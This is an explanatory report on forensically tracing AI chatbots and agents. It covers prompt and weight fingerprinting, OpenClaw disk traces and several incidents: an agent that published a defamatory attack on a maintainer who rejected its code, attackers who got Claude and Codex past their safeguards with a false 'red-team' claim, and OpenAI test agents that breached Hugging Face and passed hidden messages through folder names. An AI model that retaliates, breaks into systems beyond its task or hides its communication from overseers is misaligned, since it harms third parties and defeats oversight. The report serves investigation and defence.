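Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLIPS* that most identification techniques deliberately ignore a model's instructions and settings, because their designers wanted to catch stolen models. A scam investigator cares at least as much about the instructions as about the model.

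White and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to tell system prompts apart. When it chose between two known prompts, its accuracy ranged from 78% to 97% across six models, with an average of 87%. (The 91% in their summary is the result for only one of the models.) Accuracy was much lower when it chose among 20 prompts, where guessing gives 5%. The best result was 63%, with GPT-4o-mini, and accuracy was only about 20% with Llama and the two GPT-OSS models.

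Accuracy also depended on how the prompts differed. The classifier could tell a prompt from a two-sentence summary of it nearly 99% of the time, but from a paraphrase less than 80% of the time. This makes sense because a chatbot will behave in much the same way whether it follows the original prompt or a paraphrase.

A more basic obstacle to using this method on scammers is that it requires the text of the prompt, which the scammer has hidden. The classifier needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, and an investigator must run a chatbot with that prompt to produce them. Even an investigator who obtained one prompt would have to collect new conversations and retrain the classifier whenever the scammer changed it.

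### Comparing two conversations

White and colleagues therefore also asked the easier question of whether two conversations came from the same model and system prompt. Answering it does not require knowing the prompt.

They trained a small language model to read the chatbot's side of two conversations together and score how likely they are to match. They trained it on pairs from 15 of the prompts and tested it on pairs from five others. Both conversations in a pair were about the same topic. In non-matching pairs, both chatbots also ran on the same underlying model, so the scoring model could not rely on differences in topic or underlying model.

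The result was an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.768. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

An AUC of 0.768 is far too low to support an accusation. At its ordinary cut-off, the program identified 75% of the matching pairs but also labelled 39% of the non-matching pairs as matches.

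Pooling conversations helps because one short conversation may contain little that depends on the prompt. A cheerful chatbot and a formal one can give nearly the same answer about a refund deadline. If the investigator has 50 conversations with each chatbot, the program can compare them pair by pair and treat each comparison as a vote. The AUC rises to about 0.82 with five conversations per chatbot and to 0.943 with 50.

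Pooling votes cannot correct mistakes that recur in every conversation. With a simple majority of 50 votes, the program recognised 99% of the matches but also declared a match for 41% of the non-matches. If its errors in separate comparisons had been independent, pooling would have cut that false-match rate from 39% for a single comparison to about 5%. The most likely reason the rate didn't fall is that some different prompts produce similar behaviour, so their conversations look alike however many the investigator collects.

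If the investigator requires 72% of the votes instead of a simple majority, the false-positive rate falls to 7.3% and the program still catches 76% of the matches. These figures are probably the right ones, even though another table in the same paper shows the program catching 90% of matches at a false-positive rate of 1% and 96% at 5%. A test that good would have an AUC of at least 0.95, but the researchers report 0.943.

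As with audits for hidden objectives, false alarms outnumber real finds when matches are rare. If one of 100 known chatbots has the same prompt as a new one, the program has a 76% chance of finding it but will also wrongly match about seven of the others. These matches are still useful for deciding where to look next. Collecting 50 conversations with one scammer may be unrealistic. White and colleagues suggest that three to five conversations are more practical for scams, and that 50 is practical for checking whether a company has quietly changed a busy online service.

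A scammer can make the comparison harder by having another model rewrite every message. In tests on one of the six models, this lowered the AUC by 0.10, but pooling ten conversations brought it back to 0.94. In the same set of tests, the AUC rose from 0.69 with only the chatbot's first reply to 0.87 with three replies.

### Airlines and real scammers

White and colleagues also tested the program on five airlines' customer-service chatbots, using 50 conversations from each. They replaced the airlines' names, randomised the flight details and dropped the first turn. The AUC was 0.867 without pooling and 0.927 with the most pooling. This task was probably easier than the laboratory one, because the airlines may use different underlying models and certainly have different policies to explain. The program can therefore distinguish one company's chatbot from another's, but the test doesn't show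 that it does so by detecting the system prompt.

The scam conversations came from a system that Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built to pose as a victim. They wanted to study scams in which the criminal builds trust over weeks or months, which are hard to investigate at scale because someone has to keep talking to the criminal. White and colleagues took 471 pairs of conversations in which the same identity had made contact on Bluesky, Truth Social or WhatsApp, and re-paired them into 471 pairs with different identities.

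On the raw conversations the AUC was 0.96, largely because scammers send the same scripted messages to many people. After the researchers removed the repeated messages, it fell to 0.81 according to their results section, or 0.87 according to their introduction. A repeated script is good evidence of a link, but anyone can find it with a text search, so the lower figure better measures what the program adds.

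The labels in this test show which account made contact but not whether a language model wrote the messages, so some pairs may have matched because one person typed both.

White and colleagues call a shared model and prompt a "high-fidelity proxy" for a shared criminal organisation. That seems too strong, because unrelated operators can use the same prompt. Lee, Lv and Lee say in *PROMPRINT* that app clones built on other people's system prompts are prevalent on real platforms, and they developed a fingerprint to detect them. A scam prompt could spread in the same way if someone sold it to several gangs. One gang could also use many different prompts and appear to be several.

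A reliable match would show that two chatbots probably have the same or very similar instructions. It would not reveal the text of the instructions, who wrote them or why. A chatbot that gradually builds trust could be part of an attempted theft or a researcher's decoy, like the system that supplied these conversations.

### The claim that Huawei copied Qwen

An investigator who has the weights can compare them directly with another model's, but this can also go wrong, as a dispute in July 2025 showed. Huawei published a language model called Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June. Four days later, an unknown group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub claiming that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B.

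Pangu Pro MoE is a "mixture of experts", a model whose layers contain several alternative sub-networks, the experts, and pass each token through only some of them. A developer can build such a model cheaply by upcycling, which means copying parts of an ordinary model into the experts and then training the result further. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE this way.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), by Yoon, Chun and colleagues, compares the two models by the spread of their attention weights. Each layer of these models has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), large tables of weights that help determine how the model uses earlier words. The analysts calculated the standard deviation of each matrix, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread, which gave them four sequences per model with one value per layer. They rescaled every sequence to the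 same average and spread, so that only its shape remained, and measured the correlation between the two models' sequences.

The correlations between Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also looked at models whose ancestry is public, including one that Alibaba had upcycled from a small Qwen model, and the curves remained similar.

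Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, stating that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). This denial is weak evidence, as is the one by MJ Rathbun's operator.

HonestAGI's identity is also uncertain. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, but the paper lists six authors. The Decoder reports that someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, though an archived copy survives. This matters little to the calculation, which anyone can repeat because both companies published their weights.

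The accusers also found the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code. Huawei acknowledged drawing on other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The copyright line is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code. It is much weaker evidence that Huawei copied the weights, since a developer can use someone else's code to train a model from scratch.

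### Why 0.927 is hard to interpret

Two models with no common origin can also have a high correlation on this statistic. For example, the spread of the weights, from the first layer to the last, might be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in one six-layer model and 1, 3, 2, 4, 6 and 5 in another. The correlation is 0.89, but the models share only a tendency for the spread to grow with depth. Similar designs and training methods could produce that tendency without any copying.

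The usual formula for the statistical significance of a correlation across layers is misleading because it treats each layer as an independent observation. If neighbouring layers resemble each other, a model with dozens of layers provides far fewer independent observations than it has layers.

The analysis includes too few unrelated models to show how often they would reach the 0.927 correlation found between Pangu and Qwen. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so even if the other 65 pairs were all unrelated and all scored lower, the chance of Pangu and Qwen ranking highest by luck would still be 1 in 66, or about 1.5%. In fact, nine of the 14 models that Yoon and colleagues list came from Alibaba. Correlations within the Qwen family ran from 0.4 to 0.9. If Alibaba separately trained the two models in some of the pairs near 0.9, shared methods alone can produce values close to Pangu's.

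The similarity still deserves an explanation, because it appears in all four attention matrices and Yoon and colleagues also found it in another part of the network. But they wrote that Huawei's core contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", and a comparison of standard deviations can't show what anyone at Huawei knew.

### A test with a known error rate

A sound test of ancestry starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the two models are unrelated. The investigator chooses a measure of similarity (the test statistic) and calculates the p-value, the probability that unrelated models would score at least as high as the pair in question. The investigator also runs the test on pairs known to be unrelated, to check that it doesn't flag them more often than it should.

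*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained independently. Before training, a developer fills a new model's weights with random numbers. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from separate sets of random numbers. This is false if someone made one model by continuing to train the other's weights.

The test relies on the hidden units in each layer of a model having no natural order. The layer adds up the contributions of its many units, so shuffling them along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. The starting weights are random and the usual training methods treat all the units alike, so every order is equally likely in a model trained from scratch.

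A copied model keeps the order of the original's units. Unit 17 in the copy, for example, began as unit 17 in the original and usually still resembles it after more training. If two models are unrelated, unit 17 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than to resemble any other unit.

In its simplest form, the test measures the similarity between the two models, then shuffles the units of one of them and measures again. After 99 shuffles there are 100 results, including the original. If the models are unrelated, the original result is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so if it gives the highest similarity, the p-value is 1/100. The shuffles show how much similarity to expect by chance, so auditors don't need to train extra models for comparison.

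A p-value below 0.01 would take more shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version. It pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then checks whether the matches are in the same order. Even for a layer with only ten units, far fewer than real layers have, unrelated models would have all ten matches in order once in 3,628,800 tries.

The researchers then combine the p-values from all the layers, so weak evidence from each layer can add up to strong evidence. If each of 32 layers gave a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about one in 60 million.

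### Results on models of known ancestry

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same design and publicly documented histories. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related and 141 are not. The faster version of their test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. In the examples with Llama 2, the p-values were below 10^−307, the smallest number the software could represent normally.

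For unrelated pairs, the p-values provably spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an investigator who treats anything below 0.01 as a match will wrongly flag about 1% of unrelated pairs. This guarantee, which HonestAGI's correlation lacks, holds for any training data, provided that at least one of the two models was trained in the ordinary way.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether similar training methods make unrelated models look related. They trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At four points during training, the faster test on the weights gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so it did not wrongly flag either model as a copy of the other.

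The test also worked after much further training. Llemma, a mathematical model derived from Llama 2, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself, and its p-value was still too small to represent. The case against Huawei would require the traces to survive far more training. Yoon and colleagues cite 13 trillion tokens for Pangu, about 17 times as many as in Llemma's additional training.

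Someone who knows about the test can defeat it by copying a model and shuffling its hidden units, which does not change how the model works. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another version that uses two sets of weights feeding into the same units. Anyone who shuffles one set must shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The test matches the two models' units separately using each set and checks whether the two matchings agree. They agree if one model is a shuffled copy of the other, but only by chance if the models are unrelated.

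This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, and its values for the related pairs were all close to zero. It still worked when the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 feed-forward layers (which contain the hidden units) with a wider layer trained from scratch. It also works on models with different designs and can identify which layers they share.

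The faster test linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral whose weights were of uncertain origin, to Llama 2 70B. The p-value for the pair was too small to represent, while two unrelated models of the same design had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 when compared with Llama 2 70B. This kind of result shows that two models share an origin, but an investigator needs other evidence, such as release dates, to determine which came first or whether both descend from a third.

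### When the weights are not available

Ancestry is harder to establish from outputs. When Zhu and colleagues measured how much the models differed in the next word they predicted, Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed from it more than two unrelated models did. Further training can greatly change what a model writes while leaving clear traces of its origin in the weights.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a test that uses specially chosen prompts. For each prompt, the investigator picks two possible first tokens of the response and records which one the original model prefers. The investigator then sends each prompt to the suspect model many times to see which of the two tokens comes up more often, and counts the prompts on which the two models prefer the same token.

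As with the weights, an investigator has to try the prompts on many unrelated models to learn how much agreement is normal. If an unrelated model's preferences were like coin flips, it would agree on about 50 of 100 prompts, and would reach 80 less than once in a billion tries. But models trained on similar text may well prefer the same words, so this calculation could greatly exaggerate the evidence.

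### Applying the better test to Pangu

Zhu and colleagues published four months before Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, so their results do not cover it. The version of their test for models with different designs should suit the dispute, because an investigator could compare Pangu's experts with Qwen's layers one at a time. A tiny p-value would contradict Huawei's denial of "incremental training", but a large one would be less conclusive because 13 trillion tokens of further training might have erased the traces.

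The test also does not cover distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on text generated by another, such as Qwen. If the new model starts from its own random weights, Zhu and colleagues' definition counts it as independent, however much it learned from Qwen.

Huawei could provide better evidence itself by releasing Pangu's weights from the start of training and several later stages. If the earliest weights were random, and outsiders could confirm that training led from them to the published model, the accusation would have little support.

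## Examining an agent's files after the machine is recovered

Someone talking to a scam chatbot has to guess its instructions from its behavior. The machine that runs an agent may store the instructions in a text file, in the same folder as a dated record of the agent's actions. To learn what such a machine holds, Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun. They describe their work as the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant.

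### Learning what each action leaves behind

An examiner who seizes a computer sees only the final state of its disk and has to work out what happened before. Gruber and Hilgert instead carried out known actions and recorded the resulting traces.

The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. They then set up a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole disk an examiner can copy at any moment, and copied the disk before installing anything. After that, they took one step at a time, such as installing OpenClaw, sending the agent a text or voice message, adding a calendar event, or having it start a helper agent. They copied the disk again after each step.

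A program compared each copy with the previous one and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamp. The researchers filtered out the changes the operating system makes anyway, opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed. They then catalogued which files matter and how to read them, and released a free tool that extracts the files.

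The catalogue covers one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, Debian Linux. OpenClaw changes quickly, so a later version may keep some files elsewhere. The study also leaves out the computer's working memory and its network traffic. The comparison shows that an action produces a certain trace, but not that only that action can produce it. For example, an operator can type a note into the agent's memory file, and it may look just like one the agent wrote.

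### What the disk holds

Almost everything specific to the agent is in .openclaw, a hidden folder in the user's home directory. The runtime logs are in the system's temporary folder.

| Trace | What it holds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file and its backups | The model, the messaging channels and the permissions, with the date of the last change | The backups give only an approximate history |
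| Instruction files | The agent's character and limits (SOUL.md), periodic tasks (HEARTBEAT.md), details of machines it can connect to (TOOLS.md) | The operator or the agent may have edited them since the event |
| Memory files | Daily notes, long-term notes, facts about the user | The agent writes many of these itself |
| Schedule and run histories | Tasks that start on a timer, when each one ran and how it ended | They don't show who wanted the task |
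| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls, results, and any reasoning the model's provider returned | Someone may have altered them |
| Runtime logs | The start and end of each run and tool call, and sometimes the tools available | OpenClaw deletes old ones |

Gruber and Hilgert consider the transcripts the richest source. A transcript is a text file with one record per line, and each record has its own identifier and that of the record it follows from. When the agent uses a tool, one record gives the tool's name and exact input, and a later one gives the output, the time and whether the tool failed. A message received through Telegram also includes the sender's display name, username and account number.

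Deleting a conversation in OpenClaw removes it from the index but only renames the transcript, so an operator who thinks they have erased a conversation may have left all of it on the disk.

Other agent software can leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for running several agents together. That study recovered no written reasoning and no structured record of tool calls, partly because AutoGen's makers had phased out its runtime logging.

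### Following one action backwards

Suppose an agent at a small company emailed the customer list to an outside address at 03:14 on 12 May. The investigator starts with the tool call, which contains the address and the name of the attached file. The result of that call shows that the email went out.

Just before the tool call, the model wrote in its reasoning that the monthly summary was due and that the company's partners wanted "full figures". The investigator looks for the source of both ideas. No message from a person started this run. The schedule contains a monthly task whose run history shows a start at 03:14. A transcript from April shows the agent creating that task after receiving a request from the owner's Telegram account to send the partners a summary each month.

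The phrase "full figures" comes from a note in a memory file. Another transcript shows that the agent wrote the note on 5 May. It did so after receiving a message from the same account that the partners wanted full figures from now on, and nobody mentioned the customer list.

Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into four classes: directly instructed by the user, derived by the agent from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, and indeterminate, when the evidence doesn't settle which of these applies. The email belongs in the second class, because the agent decided that "full figures" included the customers' names. It would have been directly instructed if the owner had asked for the list to be sent, and initiated by the agent if no person had asked for anything of the kind. If the transcript from 5 May were missing, the email would be indeterminate, because nobody could tell whether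 the owner or the agent had written the note.

When an agent hands part of a job to a helper, the task appears in the helper's transcript as a message from the user, although the main agent wrote it. An examiner can easily mistake it for a person's instruction, and has to find the main agent's transcript to see whether a person was involved at all.

Timers can cause the opposite error, making an agent look more autonomous than it was. Gruber and Hilgert count a scheduled action with no user message before it as a sign of autonomy. But the operator of MJ Rathbun claims to have told the agent to set up reminders for almost everything it did. If so, nearly all its activity would look unprompted even though a person had asked it to work that way. An examiner can therefore infer little about autonomy from the run history without knowing who wanted the schedule.

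The transcript also contains more than the user saw. With Google's Gemini models, for instance, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer, without the reasoning or tool calls. The owner in the example might have received only "Summary sent", so the record of the email doesn't prove that they knew about the list.

The boundary between the second and third classes is the least clear. Almost anything an agent does falls under some broad instruction, and Gruber and Hilgert give no rule for how vague an instruction can be before the action counts as the agent's own. They also don't report how often two examiners would put the same action in the same class.

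### What the disk leaves out

Before each call to the model, OpenClaw assembles a prompt from the instruction files, the memory, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. It does not keep this prompt. It sometimes keeps a list of the files it included, but the list may describe only the latest call.

In a long conversation, OpenClaw also replaces the older part with a summary to save space, and marks the place in the transcript. An examiner can still read a warning the user gave before that mark, but the agent may have had only a summary that left it out.

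The instruction and memory files may have changed since the event. If the agent read or edited a file with its tools, the transcript contains the text as it was then, so an examiner can partly rebuild earlier versions. The transcript doesn't record edits that a person made directly in the file, but an examiner can sometimes infer them. Suppose the transcripts are complete and show that SOUL.md lacked a certain line when the agent read it on 3 May but contained it when the agent read it again on 10 May. If the agent didn't edit the file in between, a person probably added the line.

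OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up. An agent that has run for a week without a restart may still have a week of logs, and an examiner who restarts it to see how it works could destroy most of them. Copying the disk before restarting the agent is safer.

Investigators can use the logs to check the transcripts. A tool call that appears in a log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an intrusion by AI agents, it judged that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale spoofing (METR, 2026).

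Rerunning the agent may not show what happened, because its behaviour varies even in a laboratory. When Gruber and Hilgert asked the agent for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes added a line to HEARTBEAT.md. Language models generate text partly at random, the memory files differ slightly between runs, and outside services return different answers. The configuration files and folders were the same each time, but the agent's reasoning, tool choices and notes varied.

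Rerunning an agent many times with the recovered files can still show how often it takes the harmful action. If it does so in 3 of 100 runs, the files are enough to produce the action. But the reruns don't show whether the agent acted without an order in the original incident or whether the operator sent one that has since disappeared.

### Written reasoning as evidence

An agent's written reasoning has no counterpart in ordinary software, and an examiner could easily mistake it for a reliable account of why the agent acted. OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning the model's provider returns. Some models return their full reasoning as readable text, but the companies behind Claude and Gemini return a summary. If they send the original at all, it is encrypted so that outsiders can't read it. Gruber and Hilgert considered the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive, but without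 the full reasoning they couldn't check what the summaries left out.

Even the full reasoning may omit what influenced the model. Gruber and Hilgert cite two 2025 papers that found a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect how it reached its answer: *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues.

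Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question. If the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers could check whether the reasoning mentioned it. It often did not. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models, without hints, whether one thing was bigger than another, and separately whether the second was bigger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so at least one argument had to be wrong.

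This means an examiner learns little when the reasoning doesn't mention an instruction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a line in SOUL.md influenced an action, and that the reasoning mentions a real influence 30% of the time and never mentions a false one. If the reasoning doesn't mention the line, the chance that the line influenced the action falls only to about 41%. A mention would be much stronger evidence, although the second experiment suggests that the reasoning does sometimes mention false influences.

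The reasoning is most useful when it refers to something the examiner can check. In the customer list example, the words "full figures" led the examiner to a note in the memory file and then to a message from the owner's account. That message would be good evidence of what the owner had asked for even if the rest of the reasoning were inaccurate.

### MJ Rathbun without the machine

No outsider has examined the machine that ran the agent MJ Rathbun. When Scott Shambaugh first wrote about the agent on The Shamblog in February 2026, he could examine only what it had posted publicly. He had closed its code submission because matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then published an attack on him that used his record of contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, said he felt threatened, and presented invented details as facts.

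The software was fairly easy to identify. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that the account's profile had crustacean emojis, a theme associated with OpenClaw. Shambaugh could not tell which model was behind the account, what its SOUL.md contained or whose computer it was on. He already thought that probably nobody had ordered the attack, but his evidence then was largely that people generally start an OpenClaw agent and leave it alone.

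In his second post on The Shamblog, he explained how the agent could have attacked him without being ordered to. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes instructions to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. An agent that treated the rejection as an attack on its purpose might respond with an angry article. He presented this only as a possibility, and said a person could equally have asked for the article or told the agent to retaliate against anyone who crossed it.

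Shambaugh then used The Shamblog to ask the operator to send him the history of SOUL.md. As proof, he asked the sender to include a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sound test of who controls an account, because an impostor could write to Shambaugh but couldn't post the key. It wouldn't show what that person had told the agent to do.

The operator came forward in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The statement appeared on the agent's blog, which is decent evidence that the operator controlled the agent. Shambaugh then had a description of the setup, a copy of the instruction file and an account of the messages between the operator and the agent, which he published on The Shamblog.

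By this account, the operator ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so that no one company saw everything the agent did. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction to its article, the operator told it to act more professionally. The agent was still running six days after the attack, and the operator didn't explain why.

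If this is accurate, the attack fits Gruber and Hilgert's second class better than their third, because the agent was acting on the operator's standing instruction to respond however it wanted. Shambaugh classifies the same scenario as autonomous operation, which reflects that nobody chose the attack. Gruber and Hilgert's second class would also reflect that somebody had told the agent to handle its own disputes.

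The operator's denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" in a list of things they had not done. A missing "not" is much more likely than an accidental confession, but nobody outside can check the messages.

The instruction file is a little more informative, because people can compare it with the default. OpenClaw's default describes the agent as "becoming someone". MJ Rathbun's file describes it as important and adds, "Your a scientific programming God!" It also has a line about supporting free speech, with "amendment" misspelt. Models rarely make such mistakes, so a person probably typed those lines. Other lines read more like a model's writing, and the agent may have added them.

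Shambaugh uses this difference to separate two versions of the autonomous scenario. Either the operator wrote a combative file and the attack was a predictable result, or the agent gradually made the file combative through its own edits. He thinks what happened was between the two. The operator can't say when the line about free speech appeared. The copy of the file that the agent posted lacks the last several lines, so it can't be used to confirm the whole text.

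The file is poor evidence of what the operator wanted. Shambaugh points out that it contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, and that it includes an instruction not to be an asshole. Someone might have written it hoping for a public quarrel, or merely because they found the default personality dull.

Shambaugh gives a 5% chance that a person had been posing as the agent, although he cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Lowering 54% to 5% would take evidence about 22 times more likely to come from a real agent than from a person. The account's 59 hours of unbroken activity could well be that strong. The Moltbook figure may also be a bad starting point, because it concerns another site and may include people who were simply prompting their agents.

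Investigators could answer most of the remaining questions from OpenClaw's transcripts. These would contain the operator's messages from the eight hours before the attack and show whether the agent had edited SOUL.md with its own tools. Without them, Shambaugh only has records of what the agent did on GitHub. The operator could still publish the transcripts, but has had plenty of time to change them, so they would be much weaker evidence than the same files from a disk copied on the day of the attack.

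### Agents recovered from a hacked server

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes another case, in which an attacker broke into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and used it as a base for further attacks. The friend copied the attacker's working folder before the attacker could clean it up, and then cleaned the server.

The folder contained full installations of two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that the installations held more than 1,000 sessions documenting break-ins at at least 14 companies. Because the agents ran on the server, the logs included the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used vague low skill prompts in Claude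 and Codex*. The investigators would have had far less if the attacker had only passed traffic through the server.

Claude did most of the work. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes OALABS's researchers, who found that the attacker often gave only vague prompts. Claude looked up exposed services, found likely weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected passwords. Many of these steps would fall into Gruber and Hilgert's second class, like the attack on Shambaugh. That classification describes how closely a person directed each step, not how much they wanted the result. This attacker plainly wanted to get into the companies' systems, whether or not they could have named the method.

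The attacker repeatedly told the agents that this was an authorised "red-team" exercise, in which a company pays experts to try to break in. Claude produced files for the victims titled "PENTEST-REPORT", like the penetration test reports a real tester would deliver. An investigator who read only the prompts and the reports could mistake the operation for legitimate work.

The claim of authorisation is almost no evidence of intent, because a thief would also make it to get past the agent's safeguards. The rest of the record is much harder to reconcile with honest work. Some of the reports estimated what the stolen data or access might be worth. The attacker used Codex to research access brokers, criminals who sell entry to company networks, and OALABS also describes the theft of Bitcoin wallets. An honest tester doesn't usually work from a stranger's hacked server. The investigators could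 also check the claim by asking the companies, since a genuine tester would have a contract with each one.

The requests that the agent refused are also useful evidence of what the attacker was trying to do. Codex declined to scan live targets without authorisation, to navigate the dark web and to print an API key (a password that lets one program use another's services). These requests would leave no trace on a victim's computer because Codex did not carry them out, but the session logs preserved them.

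The friend's copy covers only the attacker's working folder, so anything elsewhere on the server may have been lost when the friend cleaned it. A copy of the whole disk, like those that Gruber and Hilgert made, would also have given examiners a chance to recover deleted files.

The logs also contained evidence of the attacker's identity. TechRadar reports that the sessions included the attacker's CV, with a full name, location and education history. VPNCentral adds that the logs contained work on job applications, which makes it more likely that the CV belonged to the person using the agents and was not stolen from someone else. This evidence links a name to the installation but does not prove who typed every prompt. The attacker had copied the agents and their session histories between servers that the attacker did not fully control, and someone else with access to one of those servers might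 have been able to use the agents.

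## The Hugging Face intrusion: victims, developer and outside investigators

On the hacked server that OALABS investigated, a person had told the agents to break in. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part, without being asked, in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had records of what the agents did on its servers. OpenAI had the agents' instructions and written reasoning, but for a week it did not know that they had attacked anyone.

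### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker uploaded a dataset that made one of the company's servers run hidden commands while processing it. The attacker then collected access keys and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

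Hugging Face wanted to use language models to sort through a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

The log showed that the attacker was an autonomous system of agents, probably built on software for security research. It did not show which language model the agents used or who was running them. Hugging Face suggested that the agents used either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model that had none. In fact, the models belonged to a developer that had turned off some of their safeguards for a test.

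On 27 July the company published a longer technical timeline. According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. Another passage, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, dates the first action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July. It also explains that the company knew so much because the investigators had the agents' own logs from a code sandbox, an isolated rented computer that the agents used as a base.

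The timeline still describes the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent", in the singular. Many of the agents worked through the same few outside services, so their actions probably looked to Hugging Face like the work of one attacker.

### How OpenAI found that the agents were its own

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the company discovered its part in the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool raised an alert about Artifactory, the server from which agents in OpenAI's research environment install software. Staff traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

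On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace these credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the case in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day, 21 July.

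The two matching credentials were suggestive but not conclusive. An agent had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where another attacker could also have found them, and OpenAI does not say whether the two were among those 14. Hugging Face's investigators had better evidence, having found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. An unrelated attacker would have had no obvious reason to use a server inside OpenAI's research network.

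Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it found in its records that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes most of this to an unreleased research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part, with reduced safeguards.

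OpenAI had developed the agents, operated them and started the test, so linking the attack to the company answered several questions that had been separate in earlier cases, such as that of MJ Rathbun. The link did not explain why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on the company's premises, over three visits between late July and mid-August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

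The outside investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, whereas an examiner of an OpenClaw machine often has only a summary. They also received the messages the agents sent one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they could all use Artifactory and left messages there in the names of folders. The investigators reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files from 1.2 million entries.

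Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. The agents that started using the message board usually had one of these impossible tasks.

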